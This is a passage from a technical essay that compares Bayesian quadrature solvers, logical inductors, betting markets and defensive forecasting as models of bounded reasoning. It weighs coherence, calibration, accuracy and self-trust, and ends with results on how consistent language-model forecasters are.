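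Smoother priors give faster convergence rates. Suppose that the integrand's slope, rather than the integrand, is a Brownian motion, and that the solver computes the integrand's value and slope at the end of each of $n$ equal steps. The standard deviation of the integral is then $1/(\sqrt{720}\,n^2)$. The squared norm $\lVert f \rVert^2$ is now the integral of $f''(t)^2$, so the norm of $t^2$ is 2. With ten steps, the error bound for $t^2$ is 0.00075, about a fortieth of the Wiener solver's bound after ten evaluations.

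The faster rate requires a stronger assumption. A function with a corner has an infinite norm under the smoother prior, so it has no finite error bound. Even among functions with a finite norm, for every $n$ there are some that the solver integrates badly. For example, $\sin^2(\pi n t)$ has value 0 and slope 0 at all of the solver's points, so the solver estimates its integral as 0. The true integral is ½, so the error is ½, just under the bound of 0.52.

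The standard deviation also shrinks more slowly when there are more variables, because $n$ points spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. If the prior's class consists of functions with $s$ square-integrable derivatives, where $s > d/2$, the best rate for the standard deviation is about $n^{-s/d}$. With $s = 6$, reducing the standard deviation tenfold takes about 1.5 times as many evaluations in one dimension and 46 times as many in ten.

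### Whether a guarantee in the limit is worth having

Any finite record of prices could be the start of some logical inductor, so a reasoner who knows only that her prices come from an inductor can conclude nothing about today's prices. This supports the objection that a property that holds only in the limit is of no use to an actual reasoner, who always stops after finitely many days.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this and list uncomputable convergence bounds among the drawbacks. They defend the criterion as a theoretical standard by citing Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but whose basic method of weighing many experts is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that a market of traders will provide a similar method for logical uncertainty. They also argue that engineers can make a system more reliable by relating its shortcuts to an ideal algorithm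 known to behave well.

*Logical Induction* suggests testing whether a practical approximation would learn to respect logical patterns. The test would use a limited domain, a collection of very fast traders, and standard approximation methods such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. The outcome was an open empirical question when the paper was written.

The comparison with Solomonoff supports Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm better than it supports their criterion. They describe Solomonoff's predictor as doing at least as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, and this bound applies to every finite run. Their algorithm has a similar bound, $G < 3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$, with one constant for each trader and budget. The criterion requires only that each trader's gains have some upper limit, however large. A standard for reasoners who stop after a finite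 time should therefore include the constants.

We can still use the bare criterion to assess a reasoner today, because it applies to her rule for setting prices, and we can study a rule without running it forever. For example, a short calculation showed that the Wiener solver's prices for $t^2$ fail the criterion. A proof that a rule satisfies the criterion is less informative. It rules out flaws that an efficient trader could exploit without limit, but the rule's price today may still be badly wrong.

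## Constructions that combine the two

A market can correct a solver's credences and keep useful finite bounds if it has few traders and someone keeps finding the correct answers. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework needs only a way to list traders and theorems, so it isn't tied to polynomial time. A designer can therefore choose a much smaller class of traders.

Suppose she admits only $K$ traders, gives each a budget of one dollar and a weight of $1/K$, and otherwise runs the inductor's algorithm. The firm that pools the traders still gains less than \$1 in total, and the other $K-1$ traders can cost it at most $(K-1)/K$ dollars. If $G$ is one trader's gain, then

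$$\frac{G}{K} - \frac{K-1}{K} < 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G < 2K-1 .$$

With 100 traders, each trader's gain stays below \$199, whereas the full algorithm's bound for its hundredth trader was about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. If the prover settles each mistake before the next, a trader that starts with a dollar and reinvests its winnings can find at most 55 ten-cent mistakes, compared with 746 under the full algorithm's bound.

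A solver can be one of these traders. If it gives a claim credence $q$ and the price is $p$, it buys $q-p$ shares, or sells if the difference is negative. Another trader can compare the price of a whole integral with the prices of its two halves, so even a small market can enforce relations between claims. But the market enforces only the patterns that its traders can exploit, because each good property of an inductor comes from particular traders.

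The small market also keeps the most computationally intensive step of the algorithm, the daily search for prices that suit all the sentences at once. Several older constructions avoid this search by pricing one claim at a time.

### Solvers as bettors

The simplest construction pools $K$ solvers with different priors and lets them bet against each other. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets in which every participant stakes the share of her wealth that maximises its expected logarithm. If her credence in a claim is $p_i$ and the price $p$ is lower, that share is $(p_i-p)/(1-p)$. If the price is higher, she bets against the claim by the same rule.

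When the participants' wealths $w_i$ add up to 1, the bets balance at the price

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i ,$$

so computing it requires no search. A participant's wealth is multiplied by $p_i/p$ if the claim turns out true and by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it turns out false. Bayes' theorem would update the probability that she is the right expert in exactly this way.

The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the credence it gave to what turned out to be the case. Let $L$ be the market's total log loss and $L_i$ that of participant $i$. Multiplying her gains and losses together shows that she ends with wealth $w_i\,e^{L-L_i}$. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and

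$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i} .$$

If $K$ solvers start with equal wealth, the pool's total log loss exceeds the best solver's by at most $\ln K$, for any sequence of outcomes and any number of claims. For 100 solvers, this limit is 4.6, or 0.005 per claim over a thousand claims. A forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.69 per claim.

The integral of $t^2$ shows how the pool learns. In the discussion of calibration, the Wiener solver gave a credence of 0.08 to the claim that the truth lay within 0.1 standard deviations of its estimate. The claim is false after the first two evaluations and true from the third on. If a solver whose prior has a tenth of the scale is added to the pool, it returns the same estimates with error bars a tenth as wide, so it gives each claim a credence of 0.68.

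The Wiener solver does better on the two false claims and then owns 89% of the money. After three true claims, the narrower solver owns 99%, and the price of the next claim is 67 cents. Over the first hundred claims, the Wiener solver's log loss is 248, the narrower solver's is 39.7 and the pool's is 40.4.

The pool has still not learned the pattern. Its price is an average of the solvers' credences, so it can never exceed 68 cents, and a trader who pays 68 cents for each claim wins every time from the third on. An inductor's price would tend to \$1. A pool can perform as well as its best member, but it cannot learn a pattern that none of its members has learned.

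The pool's coherence between questions depends on how the user runs it. If each solver answers all questions from one posterior, and the same wealths set every price, the prices are a fixed average of coherent credences and so are coherent. A user may prefer separate accounts for different kinds of question, since a solver that is good at averages may be bad at extremes, but the prices can then be incoherent. Suppose one solver gives a claim 0.9 and another 0.5. An account that weights them equally prices the claim at 70 cents. A second account that gives the first solver nine tenths of the weight prices the claim's negation at 14 cents. Anyone can buy both for 84 cents and collect a dollar. The bettors don't make this trade, because each bets only on her credence in the claim at hand. They also don't correct solvers that contradict themselves across separate runs.

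Every bet also has to settle before the next one. Settling a bet on an integral requires a far more accurate calculation, which makes sense only if the user checks a sample of problems and relies on the pool for the rest. The bound then covers the sample, and is informative about the remaining problems only if the sample is representative.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with fixed, randomly chosen credences who bet on 150 repetitions of an event with probability one half. The price closely followed the observed frequency. When the bettors staked only a fifth of the recommended amounts, the price followed a frequency that discounted each earlier outcome by about 4% per round. This discounting might help a pool of solvers when the problems change over time, but the simulations did not involve numerical problems.

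### Forecasts that a continuous bet cannot beat

Defensive forecasting can respond to patterns that no solver in a pool has noticed. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), published eleven years before logical induction, describes a game between a forecaster and a sceptic. In each round, the sceptic announces how many shares $S(p)$ of a claim she would buy at each possible price $p$. The forecaster then chooses $p$. The sceptic gains $S(p)(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

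If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain. He chooses a price at which $S(p)=0$ if there is one. Otherwise, he chooses 1 if $S$ is positive everywhere and 0 if it is negative everywhere. An inductor uses the same method for many sentences at once. With one sentence, the fixed point is a zero of a function on an interval, and halving the interval ten times locates it to within a thousandth. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits the basic idea to Levin and lists two later rediscoveries.

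The quality of the forecasts depends on the sceptic's strategy. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with the running error $E$, the sum of $y-p$ over all claims so far. The next claim changes the square of $E$ by

$$2E\,(y-p) + (y-p)^2 .$$

If the forecaster says 1 whenever $E$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the first term is never positive. The second term is at most 1, so $E^2 \le T$ after $T$ claims, and the average forecast differs from the fraction of claims that are true by at most $1/\sqrt T$.

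In effect, this forecaster repeats the previous outcome. On the claims about $t^2$, he forecasts 0 for the first three and 1 for the rest, so he makes only one mistake. On claims that alternate between true and false, he is wrong almost every time, although his average forecast is nearly perfect.

Calibration requires a more demanding sceptic, who compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each level of confidence. Vovk and colleagues give her the strategy

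$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i<n} K(p,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $K(p,p_i)$ is close to 1 when the two forecasts are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. If claims priced near 30 cents have come true too often, $S_n$ is positive around 0.3 and the forecaster has to choose a different price. They tested this method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. During the random bits, its forecasts almost matched those of a standard rule based on the running frequency. After the change, it moved towards 0 fairly quickly, and later towards 1, with a pause near one half.

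For a particular choice of $K$, Perdomo and Recht derive a calibration bound at every finite $T$. Let $f$ be any function from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, which selects the forecasts to check. Their inequality gives

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}\,T} .$$

The paper gives the slightly smaller bound $\sqrt{2T}$, which does not follow from that inequality, but both bounds grow at the same rate. Under the larger bound, the sum after 10,000 claims is at most 163, or 0.016 per claim.

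The bound is much weaker for a narrow range of forecasts, because selecting that range requires a steep function. For example, suppose a triangular weight peaks at 30% and falls to 0 at 25% and 35%. After a million claims, the bound on the weighted sum of forecast errors is about 7,300. If the weights add up to 100,000, the frequency of truth in this range may differ from the forecasts by about 7 percentage points.

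To be sure of passing checks at exact forecast values, instead of soft ranges, a forecaster needs randomness. Philip Dawid described a sequence in which each claim is true exactly if its forecast is below one half, like the inductor's sentence $\chi$. A deterministic forecaster's values are then always too low when they are below one half and too high otherwise. The forecaster can avoid this by rounding each forecast at random to a nearby grid value, so that 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. With about $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the total error at each value is of order $T^{2/3}$ with high probability. Claims about integrals don't depend on the forecasts, so a user of solvers can usually skip the rounding.

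These rates apply when the forecaster learns every answer before the next question. With such prompt feedback, the inductor's average bias also converges to 0, but its calibration theorems hold only in the limit. Defensive forecasting adds a rate of convergence in this case, though it provides none for claims that stay open.

The method covers yes/no claims in any order and extends to numbers. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a lemma of Takemura's in which the forecaster announces a probability distribution over a compact space, such as a bounded interval. The lemma would cover the integral $F$, because the formula shows that $F$ lies between 0 and 6.

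### Small corrections to a solver

Calibration doesn't make forecasts informative, so the forecaster must also use what the solvers know. Perdomo and Recht allow the sceptic's strategy to depend on background data, which could be the solvers' credences. They prove that the total squared error after $T$ claims then exceeds that of the best fixed linear combination of these data by at most an amount that grows as $\sqrt T$. For two solvers and a weight vector of length at most 1, their bound after 10,000 claims is 1,200, or 0.12 per claim. Always forecasting 50% gives a squared error of only 0.25 per claim, so the guarantee becomes informative only after many more claims.

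Competing with the best single expert is easier. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proves that defensive forecasting matches the best known bounds for this task. It also allows experts whose advice depends continuously on the forecast itself. Perdomo and Recht give an explicit algorithm with a total excess of at most $\ln K$ for log loss and $\tfrac12 \ln K$ for squared error. For log loss, its forecast solves

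$$p = \sum_j w_j\,f_j(p),$$

where $f_j(p)$ is expert $j$'s advice when the forecast is $p$, and the weights $w_j$ change like the wealths of Kelly bettors. If the experts ignore the forecast, the formula reduces to the price in the betting pool.

An expert who sees the forecast can correct a single flaw and otherwise copy the forecast, much as an inductor's trader does. For example, after one evaluation, the Wiener solver gave a credence of 6% to the claim that the integral of $t^2$ is negative. An added expert could recognise when an integrand is a square, give a credence of 0 to the claim that its integral is negative, and copy the forecast on everything else. Each time the forecast for such a claim is 6%, this expert's log loss is lower than the forecaster's by $-\ln 0.94 = 0.062$. With 100 experts in all, its total advantage is at most 4.6, so the forecaster can give such claims a credence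 of 6% or more at most 74 times.

This puts a finite bound on how long the combination can fail to use a fact about the formula, and the expert does not have to estimate any integral. A library of such experts could supply knowledge that a solver's prior leaves out. Each additional expert raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of experts, and $\ln 1000$ is about 6.9.

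The experts still cannot enforce coherence between claims. An inductor's trader can safely buy a claim and its negation when both cost 30 cents, but an expert that advises on one claim at a time cannot make an equivalent trade. It can recommend 70% for the negation after seeing 30% for the claim, but this advice is worse than the existing forecast if the claim is true.

Beygelzimer and colleagues, Vovk and colleagues, and Perdomo and Recht do not report a market of numerical solvers. The idea of combining solvers with experts that correct them is an inference from their theorems, and its practical value is untested. A sensible test would run the combination on many similar integrals, compare it with its best solver, and include the computation needed to check the answers.

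*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) replaces the record of settled bets with an average over problems. It treats the answer to a problem a reasoner cannot solve exactly as a random variable, and defines its expected value using average-case complexity, the theory of how hard problems are on inputs drawn at random. The definition applies to yes/no problems and to functions. It depends on a distribution over problems, as a solver's calibration does, and limits computing time to a polynomial, as the inductor's criterion does. Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some cases and behave in many ways like classical probabilities, but these are theoretical results rather than tests on integrals.

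### From credences to choices

A user of solvers also has to decide which one to run and when to stop. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a condition similar to inexploitability to such choices. In each round, an agent chooses one of finitely many options and states how much reward it expects, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

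A hypothesis, which takes the place of a trader, recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the limit, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent follows its recommendation in infinitely many test rounds. The total of rewards minus promises over these tests must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

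The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise only if tests keep showing that it is false. As with traders, the designer can restrict the class of hypotheses, for example to those a computer can evaluate within a given time or to programs of at most 8 megabytes.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with bets on π. In round $t$, one option pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. One hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises exactly $x_t$. The reward always equals the promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, the average reward exceeds the promise, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about ½. The agent's average rewards must match its estimates, so it learns to bet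 on the digit when $x_t$ is below ½ and to take the known amount when $x_t$ is above ½, with exceptions that become negligible.

The same conditions could govern how long a solver runs. Suppose an agent faces a long series of integrals like that of $t^2$. For each one, it receives a reward of 1, minus 0.01 per evaluation, only if its error is below 0.005. If it waits until the Wiener solver's standard deviation is below 0.005, it needs 58 evaluations and earns 0.42. Now suppose a hypothesis recommends stopping after four evaluations and promises 0.95. Four are enough for $t^2$, so each test of the hypothesis earns 0.96. The agent can then reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its average reward must be at least 0.95 in the limit.

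The standard now takes the amount of computation into account, as Savage wanted. The agent also needs less feedback than a forecaster who learns every answer, since it observes only the reward for the option it chose. But somebody still has to find out whether the error was below 0.005. The solver example also extends the theory beyond the bets and games that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss. The criterion has the inductor's weakness at a finite budget, since an agent that wastes 54 evaluations on each of its first million integrals can still satisfy it.

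## Which properties a bounded reasoner needs

A reasoner with limited computation has to choose which good properties to aim for. The candidates are coherence when she acts, coherence in the limit, calibration, accuracy on the question at hand, coverage of all questions, and trust in her own later beliefs. How much each matters depends on what she uses her credences for.

### Coherence on the day she acts

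The betting argument for coherence has two premises. The first is that a reasoner's credences are prices at which she would buy or sell bets. The second is that exposure to a sure loss shows a fault in her reasoning. Incoherent prices provably allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss, so the premises imply that she should be coherent.

That assumption fails when the computing needed to find the inconsistency costs more than the bets are worth. Suppose it would take a year of computing to discover that two of her prices conflict, and a bookie could win ten dollars from the conflict. Both she and the bookie would be foolish to spend the year. The argument therefore supports a weaker rule that she should look for the inconsistencies that cost less to find than they are likely to cost her. A reasoner who never bets can also reject the premise about prices.

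The accuracy-dominance argument uses errors instead of bets. It scores a set of credences by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 or 0. De Finetti showed that for every incoherent set there is a coherent one with a lower total in every possible world. For example, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain give a total of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while 0.5 in each gives 0.50. The argument's other premise is that nobody should keep her credences if other credences are certain to be more accurate.

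The size of the gain comes from geometry. Let $p$ be the list of stated credences, $q$ the nearest coherent list, and $w$ the list of truth values. The coherent lists form a convex region that contains every possible $w$, so the angle at $q$ between $p$ and $w$ is at least 90 degrees. It follows that

$$\lVert q-w\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert p-w\rVert^2 - \lVert p-q\rVert^2 .$$

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total error by at least the squared distance moved. If two credences each move by 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0002, which is seldom worth much computation.

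For logical claims, the dominance argument requires as much as the Dutch book argument. Suppose again that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. It is then a 7 in every logically possible world, so a credence of 1 in that claim beats a credence of 0.1 in all of them, but the reasoner has to compute the digit to know that. If we instead count every world she hasn't yet ruled out, no other credence dominates 0.1. Both arguments then require coherence only with the logical relations she has already worked out.

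Dominance also concerns the total error, not the error on any one claim. If a reasoner gives a true claim credence 0.9 and its negation 0.3, the nearest coherent credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Adopting them lowers her total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08, but moves her credence in the true claim further from the truth.

The same effect appears in the three separate solver runs on $t^2$, whose estimates let an arbitrageur make a profit of 1/72 of a dollar. The inequality also holds for estimates of integrals. The smallest correction moves each estimate by 1/216, so that the estimates for the two halves add up to the estimate for the whole. Alternatively, the user can condition one prior on all the values that the three runs computed. In the table below, the last column is in units of $(1/216)^2$ and all other figures are in units of 1/216.

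| | Left half | Right half | Whole | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 8 | 59 | 64 | 81 |
| Smallest repair | 7 | 58 | 65 | 78 |
| One posterior from all values | 10.5 | 58 | 68.5 | 39.5 |
| True value | 9 | 63 | 72 | 0 |

The smallest repair makes both halves worse and barely reduces the total error, while conditioning on all the values cuts the total error in half. Both methods give consistent estimates, so most of the improvement comes from sharing information between the questions. A reasoner who finds that her credences conflict should therefore return to her reasons for them, if she still has those reasons, instead of just adjusting the numbers.

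### Grading incoherence

No bounded reasoner is fully coherent, so it helps to know how far she falls short. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by the largest sure loss relative to the size of the bets. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that thinkers who cannot be coherent can still gain accuracy and protection from sure losses by approaching coherence in the right way.

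Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a measure of this kind. An arbitrageur buys $b_i$ shares of claim $i$ at price $p_i$, with negative numbers for sales, and may trade at most one share in total. The measure is the largest profit that he can guarantee:

$$\ell(p) \;=\; \max_{\sum|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i b_i\,(w_i-p_i) \;=\; \min_{q}\;\max_i |q_i-p_i| .$$

On the right, $q$ runs over all coherent lists. The guaranteed profit per share thus equals the largest price change in the smallest repair. If tickets on rain and no rain are priced at 60 cents each, the arbitrageur sells one of each for \$1.20 and pays out \$1, a gain of 10 cents per ticket. The smallest repair lowers each price by 10 cents.

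The choice of scale is open to dispute. This measure grades credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation the same as credences of 0.89 and 0.01, because both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, find this counter-intuitive. They let the arbitrageur trade against a market maker whose payments depend on the logarithms of the prices, so the arbitrageur profits more from errors near 0 and 1. The guaranteed profit is then about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

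A grade also depends on which claims we include, since adding claims can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. If we grade against the whole of arithmetic, incoherence is the same as error. A credence of 0.1 in the true claim about the digit of π gets a grade of 0.9, because the only coherent credence is 1. To measure how well someone has reasoned with the relations between claims that she has worked out, we have to grade her against those relations alone.

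### Coherence in the limit

The argument for coherence in the limit assumes that a good way of reasoning should correct its inconsistencies if it runs for long enough, and that credences which never approach coherence contain some inconsistency that no amount of computing will remove. The objection, which also applies to the logical induction criterion, is that every reasoner stops at some point, and its credences may still be incoherent when it does. Limit coherence is therefore more useful as a test for rejecting reasoning rules than as a reason to trust the credences a rule currently gives.

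The Wiener solver fails the test on the claim that the integral of $t^2$ is greater than 1/3. Elementary calculus refutes this claim, since the integral is exactly 1/3. But the solver's credence in it rises from 0.42 after one evaluation to 0.49 after ten, and tends to one half, because the solver's error shrinks faster than its standard deviation. If an inductor's theory defines integrals, its price for the claim converges to 0.

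Few decisions depend on whether an integral is exactly 1/3 or slightly above it. The solver's credence that the integral exceeds a threshold such as 0.4 does tend to 0. Limit coherence matters more to a mathematician who wants to know whether two expressions are equal than to an engineer with a safety margin.

### Calibration

People who use a forecaster's probabilities many times have good reason to want them calibrated. If they insure against every breakdown she gives a 20% chance, and a fifth of those breakdowns happen, the insurance costs and pays out about what they planned. Miscalibrated probabilities would upset those plans even if the people using them knew nothing else about the subject.

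Calibration makes a forecaster's stated uncertainty accurate without reducing it, so she can be calibrated but uninformative, as with a flat 10% for every digit of π. A calibrated forecaster's average squared error equals the average of $p(1-p)$ over her stated probabilities $p$. Suppose half of the claims are true. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has an average error of 0.25. Another, also calibrated, says 90% for some claims and 10% for the rest, and has an average error of 0.09.

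It also gives little information about a single decision. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) distinguishes asymptotic events, which belong to a very long series or a very large system, from singular events, which happen only once. The frequencies of asymptotic events give probabilities a physical meaning, but for singular events Hosni and Landes look to coherence as a foundation. An integral that an engineer computes once is singular. She can place it in a series of similar integrals, but as the contrast between $t^2$ and $g_n$ showed, the solver's record then depends on which integrals she counts as similar.

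### Accuracy and coverage

When a choice depends on one claim, a reasoner's other credences don't affect the outcome. If she will reinforce a beam only when her credence that the load exceeds the beam's limit is above 5%, she needs only a credence on the right side of 5%. This is the simplest argument for accuracy on the question at hand. However, she can't follow the rule "be accurate" directly, because she can check her accuracy only by finding the answer. She has to rely on a substitute, such as a bound on the error or a record of past success on similar problems.

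The argument for covering all questions is that a reasoner doesn't know which ones will come up, and that evidence about one may bear on another. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor isn't limited to logic. Its language could contain atomic sentences for the pixels of a webcam image as well as for arithmetic, and it would then learn about both. They also define an inductor's price for one sentence conditional on another, and prove that conditioning an inductor on a sentence, or on a growing list of them, gives another logical inductor. So one can start with an inductor that has no axioms and condition it on those of arithmetic.

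But a finite reasoner can form a credence when asked, so she doesn't need to maintain a price for every sentence. She does need to draw on the same information each time, or her answers will conflict like those of the separate solver runs. The inductor's algorithm also covers only some questions on any given day, though it eventually covers each one.

### Trust in one's own later beliefs

A reasoner who expects that another week of thinking will, on average, raise her credence in a claim already has a reason to raise it. In probability theory, this follows from the laws of conditional probability, so long as she learns by observation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it also comes to hold for logical inductors, which change their prices by thinking. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be an efficient sequence of sentences, and let $f(n)$ be a later day, such as $2n$ or $2^n$. Then

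$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big) \;\to\; 0 .$$

The second term is the inductor's expectation today of its price for $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$. That price is the output of a computation, so the inductor can be uncertain about it, as it can about a digit of π. Suppose a share of $\phi_n$ costs 40 cents today, and a contract that pays the share's price on day $f(n)$ costs 60 cents. A trader can buy the share and sell the contract, then sell the share on day $f(n)$ for what it owes on the contract and keep the 20-cent difference. If the gap kept recurring, the trader could repeat the trade without limit.

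To trust its later beliefs, a reasoner needs some knowledge of its present ones. The introspection theorem covers an efficient sequence of sentences such as "today's price of $\phi_n$ lies between $a$ and $b$". The inductor's price for such a sentence tends to \$1 if the price of $\phi_n$ is inside the interval by more than a small margin, and to \$0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin is necessary because some sentences, such as $\chi$, are about their own prices, but it can shrink towards 0 as $n$ grows.

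The self-trust theorem is more specific. Let $I$ be 1 if the later price $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is clearly above $p$, 0 if it isn't above $p$, and in between near the boundary. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and all large enough $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}_n(\phi_n \cdot I) \;\ge\; p\;\mathbb{E}_n(I) - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\phi_n$ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_n(I)$ gives the idea. An inductor may price a conjecture at 10 cents today, but on the supposition that it will later price the conjecture above 95 cents, it already values it at 95 cents or more.

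The soft boundary allows for a justified exception. Let $\phi_n$ be "my price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false. On that supposition, an inductor should and does give the sentence almost no credence, even though its credence on day $f(n)$ would be 50%. But on the supposition that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence about 50%.

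Self-trust is useful only in combination with accuracy. It is questionable in a reasoner whose later beliefs will be worse than its present ones, for example because of a programming error or alcohol. It also doesn't require insight, since a forecaster who always says 50% correctly expects to say 50% tomorrow.

The first of these theorems has a narrow counterpart for solvers, which holds exactly and from the start. Before the Wiener solver evaluates anything, its estimate of the integral is 0. After it evaluates the integrand at $t=2/3$, its estimate will be two thirds of the value there. Under the prior, this new estimate has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.54, so the expected change is zero and its typical size is known in advance. This follows from the ordinary law of conditional probability, applied to values the solver hasn't yet seen.

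Bayesian quadrature has no counterpart to the introspection and self-trust theorems for logical inductors, because its prior ranges over integrands and not over sentences about its own program. It therefore cannot represent uncertainty about whether its prior is mistaken, whether its user will later refit the prior's scale, or whether its arithmetic will finish. If the user does refit the scale, the later distribution is no longer the earlier one conditioned on more data, and even the narrow property fails.

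The solver's expectation of no change can also be wrong in a way that somebody else can predict. Suppose it has the values of $t^2$ at 2/5 and 4/5, which give an estimate of 0.320. It expects that adding the value at 3/5 will, on average, leave the estimate unchanged. But the graph of $t^2$ curves upwards, so the new value must lie below the straight line between its neighbours, and the estimate must fall, in this case to 0.312. A trader who recognises such curves could exploit the pattern in a market, so an inductor has to learn it.

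*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) imposes a similar condition on a program $\mathbb{G}$ that estimates mathematical expressions from a set of arguments. If $\Pi'$ is part of a larger set of arguments $\Pi$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y\mid \Pi') .$$

If the program uses a few arguments to estimate what its estimate would be given more arguments, the result must equal its present estimate. Like the solver's version, this condition must hold exactly and at each stage, but it covers expressions in general.

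### Four cases

The first example is an engineer who needs one integral for one decision. Her design is safe if the integral $F$ from the introduction is below 1.5. The formula gives a norm of at most 4.31, so with 61 points a tenth of a unit apart, the error of the trapezoidal estimate is at most 0.305. The estimate is about 1.14, so $F$ is certain to be below 1.5 and she needs no more evaluations. The solver suits her better than a logical inductor because she can work out how many evaluations she needs, whereas the logical induction criterion gives no date by which a price becomes reliable. She needs the bound on the norm, but has only limited use for calibration and none for coverage or self-trust.

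Coherence matters more in a simulation with many linked quantities, because conflicts between intermediate results carry over into later ones. A team that models a heart can't use a pressure and a flow that contradict each other. A solver with one joint prior is again better when the links are linear, since its answers agree from the first evaluation. As the table for $t^2$ showed, it also uses each computed value for every question it bears on. An inductor would also learn the nonlinear links that a normal prior leaves out, but nobody could say when. A practical compromise is to let the solver produce the estimates and add a few checks that take little compute for the nonlinear links that matter most.

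The order of priorities changes when an opponent bets against the reasoner. The reasoner can protect herself from sure losses by charging a fee. If her prices have incoherence $\ell$, no set of bets guarantees more than $\ell$ per share, so a fee of $\ell$ per share removes every sure profit. In the rain example, 10 cents a ticket is enough. The fee doesn't stop an opponent who knows more than the reasoner from profiting. An opponent who has noticed that the Wiener solver is too cautious about $t^2$ can pay 8 cents plus the fee for claims that turn out true every time.

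If an opponent bets on a pattern in the reasoner's credences, the logical inductor is the better model, because the logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can profit from such a pattern forever. But she can go bankrupt before the opponent's profits stop. A small market with a known limit on each trader's gains protects her better, provided that it includes her opponent's strategy. An opponent with a much faster computer can beat either model, so she should decline to bet with him.

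The two models help a reasoner predict different things about her own later conclusions. A solver with a fixed prior can compute exactly how narrow her error bars will be after ten more evaluations, which is often all she needs to decide whether to continue. Only the inductor has suitable credences about the course of a proof or a program. For example, it can predict that long searches for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail. Let $f$ be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if arithmetic is consistent, an inductor's price on day $n$ for "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols" tends to \$1. Its price for "arithmetic is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms cannot settle that sentence.

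The same holds for programs that never stop. Even if the theory cannot prove that a program runs forever, the inductor's price for "it stops within $f(n)$ steps" tends to 0. Someone who has waited a long time for a program needs this kind of belief to decide whether to keep waiting, but this theorem also does not specify when the price will get close to 0.

### Coherence and accuracy in language models

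Language models give probabilities for many kinds of claims. They are neither inductors nor solvers, so they offer a separate test of whether coherence and accuracy go together. Researchers usually ask the model each question in a fresh session, which resembles running a solver separately for each quantity.

Paleka and colleagues tested several models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They took forecasting questions, all since resolved, from prediction markets and news articles, and generated groups of logically related questions. Ten checks covered relations such as negation, paraphrase, implication and conditional probability. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups. A forecaster failed a group if its credences would guarantee an arbitrageur at least as much profit as credences of about 0.5 in a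 claim and 0.6 in its negation. On the negation check, o1-mini failed 58% of the groups from prediction markets and 52% of those from news articles.

Consistency went with accuracy on some checks but not others. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score (the average squared error). A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

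| Check | Prediction markets | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two claims ("or") | 0.14 | −0.24 |
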